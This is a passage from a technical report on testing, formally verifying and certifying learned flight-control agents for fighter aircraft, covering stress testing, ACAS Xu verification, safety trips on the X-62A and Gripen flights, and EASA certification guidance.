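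Testing an agent in the simulator where it trained is weaker still, because an agent that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator will pass every test that contains the same error. A second, separately built simulator would catch some of these cases, but not those caused by errors in flight data that both simulators use.

Simulation is better at comparing two systems than at measuring how safe either one is. The FAA developed a collision-avoidance system called ACAS X to replace the older TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports comparisons of the two from several sets of simulated encounters, the largest with more than 75 million. In every set, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally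 and 100 feet vertically. The reductions ranged from 17% to 54%. But the probability for TCAS alone ranged from about 1 in 4,600 encounters in one set to 1 in 24 in another, depending mostly on which encounters the researchers chose to simulate.

### Searching for failures

Random simulation spends almost all its time on uneventful flights. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ is their probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over $N$ flights is

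$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{flight } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose an agent can crash only in a gust that occurs on one flight in a million. Engineers simulate the gust on one flight in ten, which is 100,000 times its real frequency, so they count each crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated flights produce 20 crashes, the estimated rate is one crash in five million flights. Simulating the gust at its real frequency would take about 100 million flights to produce 20 crashes. The estimate still depends on knowing how common the gust is, and engineers must already suspect that gusts can cause crashes.

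*Adaptive stress testing* needs less prior suspicion, because a reinforcement learner searches for the failures. It controls the disturbances in the simulation instead of the aircraft under test, and it earns

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t) & \text{for the disturbance at each step before the end}\end{cases}$$

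where $R_E$ is a bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the learner looks for the most likely way to cause a collision. Without that term, it could simply have one pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that the collision-avoidance simulator is too complicated to control in every detail. The learner therefore chooses the seeds for its random-number generators.

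Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was developing it. Their search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

Several of the collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same climb rate and closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

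These results are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near miss and the learner then looked for the worst continuation. Lee and colleagues also state that when a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the encounter is safe or the search missed something. The simulated conditions were easier than real flight in some respects, with noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay.

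The method treats the system under test as a black box, so it should suit a neural network as well as ACAS X. For a combat agent, the learner could control the opponent, the wind and the sensor errors. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion's "Gremlin" did something similar during training, but an adversary that helped train an agent is a poor test of it. Testers need a new adversary, and they need to repeat the search whenever engineers retrain the agent on the failures the search found.

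### How a solver proves something about a network

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including those that testers didn't think to simulate. Much of the field developed around ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones that advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its original design looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

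Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It has 300 hidden units in six layers and gives each of the five possible pieces of advice a score, with the lowest score marking the best advice. To verify a network $N$, engineers choose a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and ask whether

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

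The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The difficulty comes from the hidden units, which are *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes

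$$y = x - \max(0,\; 2x-1)$$

and engineers want to prove that $y$ is never negative. Looking only at ranges doesn't settle it. Both $x$ and the ReLU's output lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ might be as low as −1. But the solver can split the problem in two. When $x$ is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs zero and $y = x$. When $x$ is larger, $y = 1 - x$. Neither is ever negative, which completes the proof.

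Each case is an ordinary linear problem, which computers solve easily, but 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of them. The solver lets ReLUs temporarily hold impossible values while it looks for a counterexample, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of values each unit can take, which often shows that a unit must always be on or always be off. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

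| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "no turn" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "no turn" is never the worst-scored advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "no turn" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
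| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network tested | – |

Katz and colleagues point out that earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, that would have shown only that fewer than about two encounters in a million go wrong. The proofs, by contrast, hold for every input in the regions they cover.

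But a proof is only as useful as the property being proved. The second property in the table was false for 35 networks, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn away from a distant intruder. A person had to look at the counterexamples and judge whether the network or the written property was wrong.

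The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Reluplex itself rounded numbers to save time, and its developers acknowledge that its answers therefore carry no strict guarantee. The aircraft's computer rounds too, so a property that holds only by a narrow margin in the proof might fail in flight. Tiny differences between processors were enough to change the results of PHANG-MAN's dogfights.

### What current tools can prove

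Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. In a competition held in July 2026, three of the thirteen tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions, with less than two minutes for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The set includes the questions on which Reluplex ran out of time. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

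The best tools now begin by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. In the small example, $\max(0, 2x-1)$ never rises above $x$, so $y$ can't be less than $x - x = 0$, and the solver doesn't need to split. The tools split a unit only when its lines are too loose. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once.

Tools can also handle much larger networks, but usually for narrower questions. On image classifiers with a few million weights, the best tool settled 80% of 200 questions, each about small changes to one picture. The team that built this tool had also proposed the questions, after removing those that a simpler method could prove. A flight agent has fewer inputs, but engineers want guarantees over a wide range of flight conditions. The competition's control problems are closer to this because they cover a whole bounded set of states, but they have at most six state variables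 and about 4,000 weights. PHANG-MAN's flying policies have about forty times as many hidden units as an ACAS Xu network. The single-layer arrangement of these units may help, so it is hard to predict how well the tools would work.

Engineers also have to trust the tool. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which made one error. The runner-up had no errors on record, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams a year earlier. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would help a safety case more than another increase in speed.

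### Following the aircraft over time

A network can give reasonable advice in each situation and still cause a collision, for example by switching between left and right until it is too late to turn either way. Ruling this out requires *closed-loop* verification, which analyses the network and the aircraft's motion together. The most direct method starts with a set of possible states and calculates every command the network could give in them. It then calculates where those commands could take the aircraft, and repeats from this new set of states.

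The calculated set has to contain every state the aircraft could reach, but it usually contains impossible ones too. Suppose an agent pulls up hard when the aircraft is low and gently when it is high. If the solver records the range of heights and the range of pulls separately, it must allow for a gentle pull at low height, which never happens. The next step starts from these impossible states as well as the real ones, so the error grows. If each step makes the set 1% too large, then at fifty steps a second it is 1.6 times too large after one second and about 145 times too large after ten. By then the set probably includes a crash, and the calculation can't show whether the aircraft could actually crash.

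Dividing the starting set into small pieces reduces the error but requires much more computation. Splitting each variable's range into ten gives 100,000 pieces for a problem with five variables, and $10^{17}$ for So and Fan's F-16 problem, which has 17.

Collision-avoidance advice is one of the easier cases to verify, because the network makes one decision at a time based on a few variables, and other systems fly the aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs of safety for two such systems, both simplified, open-source examples based on early versions of ACAS X. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved collisions impossible with the actual ACAS Xu networks.

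Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, traced backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them, rounding the states to keep the number of cases finite. They assumed perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight. They found the system unsafe even under these assumptions, which makes the result stronger because slow responses and bad sensors cannot explain the collisions. ACAS Xu seems to be the largest aircraft case in which researchers have settled the closed-loop question. Solvers had already proved many sensible properties of its networks, one command at a time, but those proofs did not rule out a collision.

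There is a way to avoid the growing error. The barrier condition from run-time filters can also serve as a property to prove. If $\pi(x)$ is the agent's command in state $x$, engineers ask a solver whether

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big[f(x)+g(x)\,\pi(x)\big] + k\,h(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } h(x)\ge 0$$

For the altitude floor, this means checking that, at every height and speed in the safe set, the agent pulls up at least as hard as the filter would require. If it does, the modelled aircraft never leaves the safe set, however long the flight. An agent that issues commands at intervals also needs a small margin. The solver checks each state once without following a path, so no error accumulates.

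But engineers still have to find a suitable $h$, which is difficult for a full aircraft. They also have to describe the aircraft's motion in a form the solver can handle.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

What current tools can verify may depend partly on how engineers train networks. In one set of competition problems, a program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more ReLUs that can be either on or off, which makes it harder to verify. Since networks with the same behaviour can differ in how hard they are to verify, it makes sense to train for the easier kind.

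Researchers have done this for a small flight problem. They trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, together with a *Lyapunov function*. This is a quantity that should keep falling until the quadrotor settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The solver then only has to check that the quantity falls from each state. The competition included 80 questions about this controller, each covering one ring-shaped region of states. Two tools settled all of them, proving 68 and finding violations in the other 12, averaging less than half a minute per question. No other tool proved any, so success depended on the solver as well as the training.

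So that the solvers could handle the problem, the researchers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation, which differs from the equations, and the equations would themselves differ from a real quadrotor.

Results from control problems with learned safety certificates also look encouraging. These certificates play the same role as $h$ in the barrier condition. The competition included two versions of each, one from before and one from after extra training intended to make it valid. The best tools proved half of the twelve certificates valid and found errors in the other half. This split is consistent with the extra training having worked every time, but Ladner and colleagues don't report which certificates passed.

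Training a network to be easier to verify can make it worse at its task. Image classifiers trained to resist very small changes to a picture were 84% accurate on unaltered images, and a solver could prove that 66% of test images were classified correctly and would still be after any such change. For classifiers trained to resist changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. A wider network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but the solver could prove fewer of its classifications, partly because it ran out of time on 14% of the questions instead of 7%. A combat agent may not lose as much performance. If it did, an air force would have to choose between an agent that wins more often and one about which engineers can prove more.

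### What remains for the safeguard

Each kind of evidence leaves a different set of dangers for run-time assurance to handle.

| Evidence | What it can establish about a flight agent | What it leaves to the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free flight hours | A failure rate below about 3 divided by the hours flown | Rarer failures and conditions not yet flown |
| Simulated hours | Which of two agents fails less often, and moderate failure rates if the simulator matches flight | Situations the simulator gets wrong |
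| Adaptive stress testing | Particular failures and how they come about | Failures the search missed or couldn't produce |
| Proof about single commands | No command in a stated region breaks a written rule | Harmful sequences of commands, and states outside the region |
| Closed-loop proof | The modelled aircraft stays within a limit | Bad sensor data and differences between the model and the aircraft |

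The safeguard also makes testing more manageable. The safeguard in the earlier example fails once in 100,000 interventions, regardless of what the agent got wrong, so it is enough for the agent to need it less than once in 10,000 hours. Testers can show this with 30,000 hours in which the agent never needs the safeguard, instead of three billion hours. Demonstrating the safeguard's failure rate by testing alone would take 300,000 successful interventions, but engineers can also verify it by conventional methods.

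Even 30,000 hours would take a century in one test aircraft flying 300 hours a year, so most of them would have to be simulated. To trust the simulated hours, engineers need to know how often the simulator is wrong. They can learn some of this without flying an agent, by checking whether the simulator reproduces ordinary F-16 flights that air forces have already recorded. The recordings help least with the unusual manoeuvres that an agent may invent, because human pilots seldom fly them.

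## How have learned agents been cleared to fly with a pilot aboard, and what did the flights show?

Learned agents have flown full-size fighter jets since December 2022. Nobody certified them first because, as Col. Valpiani says in a DARPA video quoted by The War Zone, neither civil nor military authorities had a way to do it. Test teams instead limited what an untrusted agent could do with the aircraft and kept a pilot ready to take over. This made the flights acceptably safe but hard to interpret, since a trouble-free flight may be due as much to the limits as to the agent.

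### The limits around the agent

On the X-62A, the agent sends its commands to an on-board simulation system, much as it sent them to a simulator in training. A separate system of *safety trips* monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they installed new computers for learned agents in 2022. Calspan, which supports the aircraft's operations, describes the unmodified safety systems as the ultimate protection in these tests.

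The trips confine the agent to part of the F-16's normal flight envelope. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the situation still looks bad just after a trip and then slowly improves. He also said all these flight tests had been rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

It is less clear what kept the X-62A from hitting another aircraft. The War Zone describes the trips as part of the agents and says the trips helped avoid collisions. But Hobbs and colleagues describe them as a separate monitor of the flight envelope, and their Have Leash plan adds another system to prevent collisions. They also describe Have Raider, an earlier formation test on the same aircraft with a conventional controller. In that test, the automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the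 main protection.

The Defense Department says the team trained and tested the dogfighting agents to avoid collisions "in advance of formal verification methods" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024). Keeping the aircraft apart therefore probably depended a good deal on the agent's training and on the pilots in both aircraft.

The team also had rules for stopping a fight. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems, gives two "knock-it-off" limits, a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The altitude limit leaves a pilot a reasonable chance of recovering. Edwards is about 2,300 feet above sea level, so if the limit is measured from sea level, a pilot whose agent crossed it while descending at 200 m/s would have about 9 seconds to begin a 40 m/s² pull-up.

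The separation limit gives much less time. Two aircraft closing head-on at 1,200 mph cover the last 1,000 feet in just over half a second. Calling off the fight at that point would prevent a second dangerous pass but could hardly affect the first, so the agent had to start turning away well before it reached the limit.

### Changing an agent within hours

Permission to fly was based on the safety trips, the restricted flight envelope and the pilots. None of these changed when engineers loaded a new agent, so the team didn't need new evidence about each network.

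The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers sometimes swapped one programme's agent for another's in minutes, so both programmes could fly within hours of each other. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers also updated flight-control software overnight and flew it the next morning. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Valpiani says that they loaded changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in flight.

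Changes made in an hour were more likely to be brief extra training, new settings or a choice between versions prepared in advance than whole new agents. PHANG-MAN's flying policies each took up to a month to train, and a Swedish project described below needed three or four days per agent.

The trips also restrict what a team can test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* argues that safeguards which switch to a fixed backup can be too conservative for manoeuvres at the edge of the envelope. The automatic filter that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes takes over gradually instead. It mixes the incoming command with a backup manoeuvre,

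$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}$$

and raises $\lambda$ from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. The filter supervised a human pilot in its X-62A tests, so they don't show how a learned agent would behave behind it.

### From simulated opponents to a piloted F-16

Learned agents first flew between 1 and 16 December 2022, in 12 flights shared between DARPA's ACE programme and an Air Force programme for combat beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated. The agents flew for more than 17 hours, according to I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*. Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the agents for ACE.

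DARPA had planned to fly small aircraft first but skipped that stage because the X-62A was available. This saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Hefron reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems.

Over a couple of weeks in September 2023, the X-62A fought a piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, in which the agent tried to escape, then let the agent attack, and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose. Two pilots were aboard the X-62A. According to published accounts, the aircraft came no closer than about 2,000 feet, a much more cautious approach than the near-collisions that won the AlphaDogfight Trials.

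The number of flights is uncertain. DefenseScoop reports 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, which would include the dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights took place before the dogfights. It is also unclear whether the total includes the December flights that belonged to the other programme.

Shield AI says that before its agents flew, they had to win more than 90% of the fights they started on the attack and lose fewer than 10% of those they started in defence. Engineers also scored them on how smoothly they used the controls and how efficiently they used g. After passing in simulation, an agent ran on real aircraft hardware on the ground before flying under supervision.

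These tests still missed a problem that pilots noticed in the air. The agent closed too aggressively when lining up to shoot, which made the fights difficult to fly. The pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers added this constraint in training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety, though it gives no figures. This is a rare documented case in which a flight changed what an agent was trained to do. The trips allowed the team to fly the flawed agent, but a trip could only have ended the fight, so the team corrected the flaw through training.

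Flights against piloted aircraft continued in 2024. In May, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat of the X-62A while a Shield AI agent developed from the AlphaDogfight winner flew it against an F-16. A safety pilot sat behind him, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

### Later flights in Sweden and the United States

| Programme and aircraft | Date | Number of flights | Task | Who was aboard |
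|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Gripen E | 28 May–3 June 2025 | 3 | Long-range combat, on the third flight against a piloted Gripen D | Safety pilot |
| Have Remy, X-62A | February 2026 | Not given | Evading simulated missiles | Pilots ready to take over |
| Have Heat, X-62A | Announced August 2026 | 8 | 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet, using an infrared sensor | Safety pilot, as on all such X-62A tests |
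| VENOM, modified F-16 | Announced July 2026 | Not given | Flight under an agent's control | Pilot with a switch between human and AI control |
| Saab's own agents, Gripen E | Announced November 2026 | Not given | Long-range combat | Not stated |

The Swedish manufacturer Saab put Centaur, an agent from the European defence company Helsing, on its current Gripen E fighter. The agent flew the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire, according to Saab (2025). DefenseMirror's *Saab Tests AI Co-Pilot in Gripen Fighter Jet for First Time* reports that on the third flight, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles and cut off data from the command system to test how the agent responded.

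The project took less than five months from its start to the first flight, according to the head of Saab's advanced programmes (Nilsson, in *AI on wings*). Nilsson's timeline appears to leave 19 days for final testing and permission to fly. Helsing delivered a new agent each week, trained for three or four days on about 30 years of simulated flying. Nilsson calls Centaur the first AI in a "fully certified series aircraft" in controlled airspace, but that certification applies to the aircraft rather than the agent. The agent ran as an application on the Gripen's ordinary computers, and the timeline lists a permit to fly, which is narrower than certification for service.

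Long-range combat gives a pilot more time than a dogfight. Two aircraft 20 miles apart and closing at 1,200 mph have a minute before they meet. But the Gripen E has only one seat, so nobody else in the cockpit can notice an error the pilot misses.

**Have Remy** and **Have Heat** both used agents from Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works. In Have Remy, engineers selected the best agents in simulation. A pilot took off and handed over control with a tablet, and the agent carried out planned manoeuvres against simulated missiles, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* dates the tests to 23 February 2026. Because the missiles were simulated, the physical danger came mainly from how hard and how low the aircraft flew.

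In Have Heat, the agent flew the X-62A into position using real sensor data from an infrared pod that tracked the T-38. In earlier American tests, agents had largely worked from simulated or ideal target data. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts, but not how many attempts failed or ended in a safety trip. It says that integrating and ground-testing the agents took three months.

**VENOM** moves the work from a single experimental aircraft to standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA attributes the safety of the tests to this arrangement, and its announcement does not mention automatic trips like the X-62A's. If the kit has none, the team would have to rely more on the pilot, and frequent changes of agent would be harder to justify. DARPA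 plans to use the aircraft to test several agents at once, and eventually to have human pilots direct teams of drones.

### What the safety claims count

In the DARPA video, an official says that there were no violations of training rules during the ACE flights. Kohler writes that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots never had to take control away from the agent during the earlier flights either.

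All three could be true even if the automatic trips had disconnected the agent many times. A trip gives control to the pilot without anyone touching the switch, and the aircraft may reach one of its 200 limits without breaking a training rule. The official accounts don't include the number of trips. Gray, who was a safety pilot for ACE, described to The Air Current what a trip feels like, but the aircraft has used the system for decades, so he may have been describing a trip that didn't involve a learned agent.

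The number of trips is probably the most useful figure missing from the public record. It would show how often the agent needed its safeguard, and therefore how reliable the safeguard has to be. A list of the limits that caused the trips would also help, because exceeding a roll-rate limit at high altitude is less worrying than diving towards the ground. The speaker who reported no violations also said that the X-62A's safety features had been "instrumental" in letting the team take greater technical risks.

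The official count of training-rule violations is zero, but it also leaves out some unsafe or unwelcome behaviour. Pilots complained about how the agent closed for a shot, and Valpiani told Defense One that some of the agents' behaviour differed from what the team expected. He defined trust as whether an agent achieves its objectives while complying with the norms of dogfighting, but pilots can find an agent hard to predict even when it meets that definition.

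Twenty-one flights without a violation are too few to support the conclusion in Flying that the agent flew as safely as a human. Human pilots also complete most flights without breaking the rules. A pilot who broke a rule once in a hundred flights would still have about an 81% chance of completing 21 in a row without a violation, compared with 98% for a pilot who broke one once in a thousand.

The results of the fights remain classified, which also limits the safety evidence. An agent can easily avoid collisions by never pressing an attack, so without knowing whether the agents fought effectively, outsiders can't tell if they obeyed the rules under pressure or flew too cautiously for the rules to matter. Nilsson's slides include slightly more about Centaur, giving the result as "50/50" in May 2025, but they don't explain what he counted.

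### What Saab means by safety "from the outset"

In November 2026, Saab announced that it had flown agents it had developed itself. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents learned over millions of simulated flight hours and were continuously evaluated against "defined objectives", and that "safety and control are integrated into the development process from the outset."

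This might mean that the training objective penalises dangerous flying, that engineers limit the agent's commands, that they test it thoroughly before each flight, or only that safety staff join the project early. These measures would provide very different protection. The wording refers to the development process, so it doesn't commit Saab to a particular training objective. The announcement does not include the objectives or the number of flights, breaches or takeovers.

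Saab has said in interviews that it tests its agents in difficult simulated conditions, including jamming, and puts them on the aircraft only once they have proved effective, according to NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, which summarises a FlightGlobal article. But an agent can be effective in combat without being safe, as Heron's agent showed. Saab also says that developing everything itself gives it full control over how the agents work and how it verifies them. Owning the software makes testing easier, but it doesn't let engineers predict how a network will behave in situations they haven't tested.

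Nilsson says the harder question is how to turn these flights into a reliable capability, according to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab nevertheless expects operational testing or use within months.

### What a few dozen flights can show

The December 2022 flights averaged about 1.4 hours under an agent's control, so 21 flights at that rate would total about 30 hours. If the agents had no failures in that time, the rule from the testing calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about one failure every 10 hours. Likewise, if all 27 Have Heat intercepts were safe and independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten intercepts.

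Even these limits are optimistic, because they treat all the agents as one. ACE flew agents from four developers and changed them almost daily, so any single version may have flown only a few times. The tests also took place inside a restricted envelope, with cooperative opponents and pilots ready to end the fight, so they are weak evidence of the failure rate in service.

If the trips never acted in those 30 hours, which is an optimistic assumption, the flights would support a claim that the agents needed their safeguard less than once every 10 hours. Paired with the safeguard from the earlier example, which fails once in 100,000 interventions, the agents would have an overall failure rate of less than once in a million hours. That would be good for an experimental aircraft, but the limit for catastrophic failures is a thousand times lower.

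Real flights are much better at revealing a simulator's common errors than its rare ones. If an error affects half of all engagements, five engagements have a 97% chance of exposing it. If it affects one in a thousand, 50 engagements have only about a 5% chance. The agent's aggressive approach was probably a common error, since pilots noticed it during early flights, after Shield AI's agents had fought millions of simulated dogfights a day.

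A flight also tests things that a simulator may leave out or get wrong, such as delays in the aircraft's computers, noise from an infrared sensor and the handover between agent and pilot. One flight that contradicts the simulator can show that its results are unreliable in those conditions, however many simulated hours support them. A pilot aboard also feels the sustained g-loads of a dogfight, which most ground simulators can't reproduce, and can judge whether the agent's manoeuvres are predictable and tolerable.

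More aircraft will help with the shortage of flight hours. The Air Force planned to convert six F-16s for VENOM, according to The War Zone. If each flew 300 hours a year under an agent's control, the six would take almost 17 years to reach the 30,000 hours in the earlier example. Those hours would count fully as evidence of an agent's reliability only if engineers left the agent unchanged, but the aircraft are attractive mainly because they let engineers keep modifying it.

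## What would a regulator need in order to certify such an agent?

No civil or military authority appears to have certified a learned flight-control agent for regular service. The agents on the X-62A and the Gripen had permission only for particular test flights. Regulators have published a good deal about what they would ask of a trained network, but most of it suits systems that recognise images or give advice. EASA first proposed guidance on reinforcement learning in June 2026.

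### How much the pilot hands over

EASA sets out what it expects from developers in a series of concept papers. They aren't binding, but EASA can write parts of them into the conditions for a particular certification project. It had begun doing this by the time it published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023).

The framework starts with how the AI and a person divide the work. EASA (2026) summarised the levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

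| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts sensor data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person take in information or decide | A tool that suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | An agent that flies while a safety pilot watches |
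| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | An agent that flies an airliner while the only pilot on duty sleeps |

An agent on the X-62A belongs at Level 2, because the pilot oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA's latest concept paper divides this level into *cooperation* and *collaboration*, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach that person's goal, while in collaboration the two share a goal and keep each other informed. DARPA's plan for pilots to command a mission while the agent fights looks more like collaboration.

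This placement assumes that the pilot can actually oversee the agent. In a close pass, the pilot may have less than three seconds to stop a wrong turn, so the agent then has full authority in practice, as at Level 3. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal situations. For a dogfighting agent, the pilot's role would be realistic in only some manoeuvres. Its developers would be wise to prepare the evidence for Level 3 even if the agent is formally classified as Level 2.

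### How much harm a failure could do

The AI level describes only the human's role. The amount of evidence needed for certification depends on how much harm a failure could do. Regulators grade this with the same design assurance levels, A to E, that apply to conventional software. An agent whose errors could destroy the aircraft would normally need level A.

EASA's 2024 guidance ruled out certifying a learned flight-control agent, because such an agent fails two of its conditions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA would at first accept no learned component at level A or B. It would also accept only *supervised learning* done before flight, in which a network learns from examples that come with the right answers.

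A run-time safeguard may offer a way round the first condition. ARP4754B, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, can allow designers to assign a level as low as C to a function whose failure could be catastrophic, if an independent level A function prevents the catastrophe. An agent with a level A safeguard might therefore qualify for level C, which EASA's initial limits permit.

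It is less clear whether EASA would agree. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA gives no reduction just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. The developers would have to show that the safeguard works whatever the agent commands, and that no single fault can make both the agent and the safeguard fail.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes a proposal to credit AI for the accidents it prevents. An AI that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The proposal excludes the most catastrophic failures, so it would not help an agent that could fly the aircraft into the ground.

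### Learning assurance, from requirements to the aircraft

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which makes a W. *Learning assurance* is the planned work of finding and correcting errors in that process, until the developers can show that the model meets its requirements, generalises to new situations and withstands small disturbances. For a flight agent, the steps would run roughly as follows:

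1. **Requirements.** The developers write down what the agent must do and define its operational design domain. For a combat agent, this would include altitudes, speeds, aircraft weights, sensor errors and the number of other aircraft.
2. **Data.** They show that the training and test data are accurate, complete and representative of that domain.
3. **Training.** They record the process well enough to trace each version of the network back to the data and the training run that produced it.
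4. **Model verification.** They measure performance on data the network has not trained on, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it could do in service.
5. **Installation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. **Verification on the aircraft.** They test the installed network within the complete system and keep monitoring it in service.

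The installation step would have caught the differences between processors that changed PHANG-MAN's results. Under EASA's guidance, developers who later change the processor must also identify which evidence to produce again.

Some of the usual evidence has little value for a neural network. Software testers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may contain a mistake. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a network, because every input passes through all its neurons. Developers also can't trace a requirement to the code that implements it, or show which rule produced a command. They partly make up for this by showing that the aircraft was within the agent's operational design domain, the conditions for which they had checked the agent.

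EASA also asks for explanations that suit their audience. Pilots need timely information they can act on, such as SoarTech's display of the agent's next manoeuvre. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail and recorded data. If investigators have a frozen network's recorded observations, they can reproduce its commands by running it again on the same kind of processor. They can also check what the agent would have done at a slightly different height, which a pilot couldn't reliably tell them from memory. Reproducing a command doesn't explain it, however, and where developers can't explain the network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk.

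### A reward in place of labelled data

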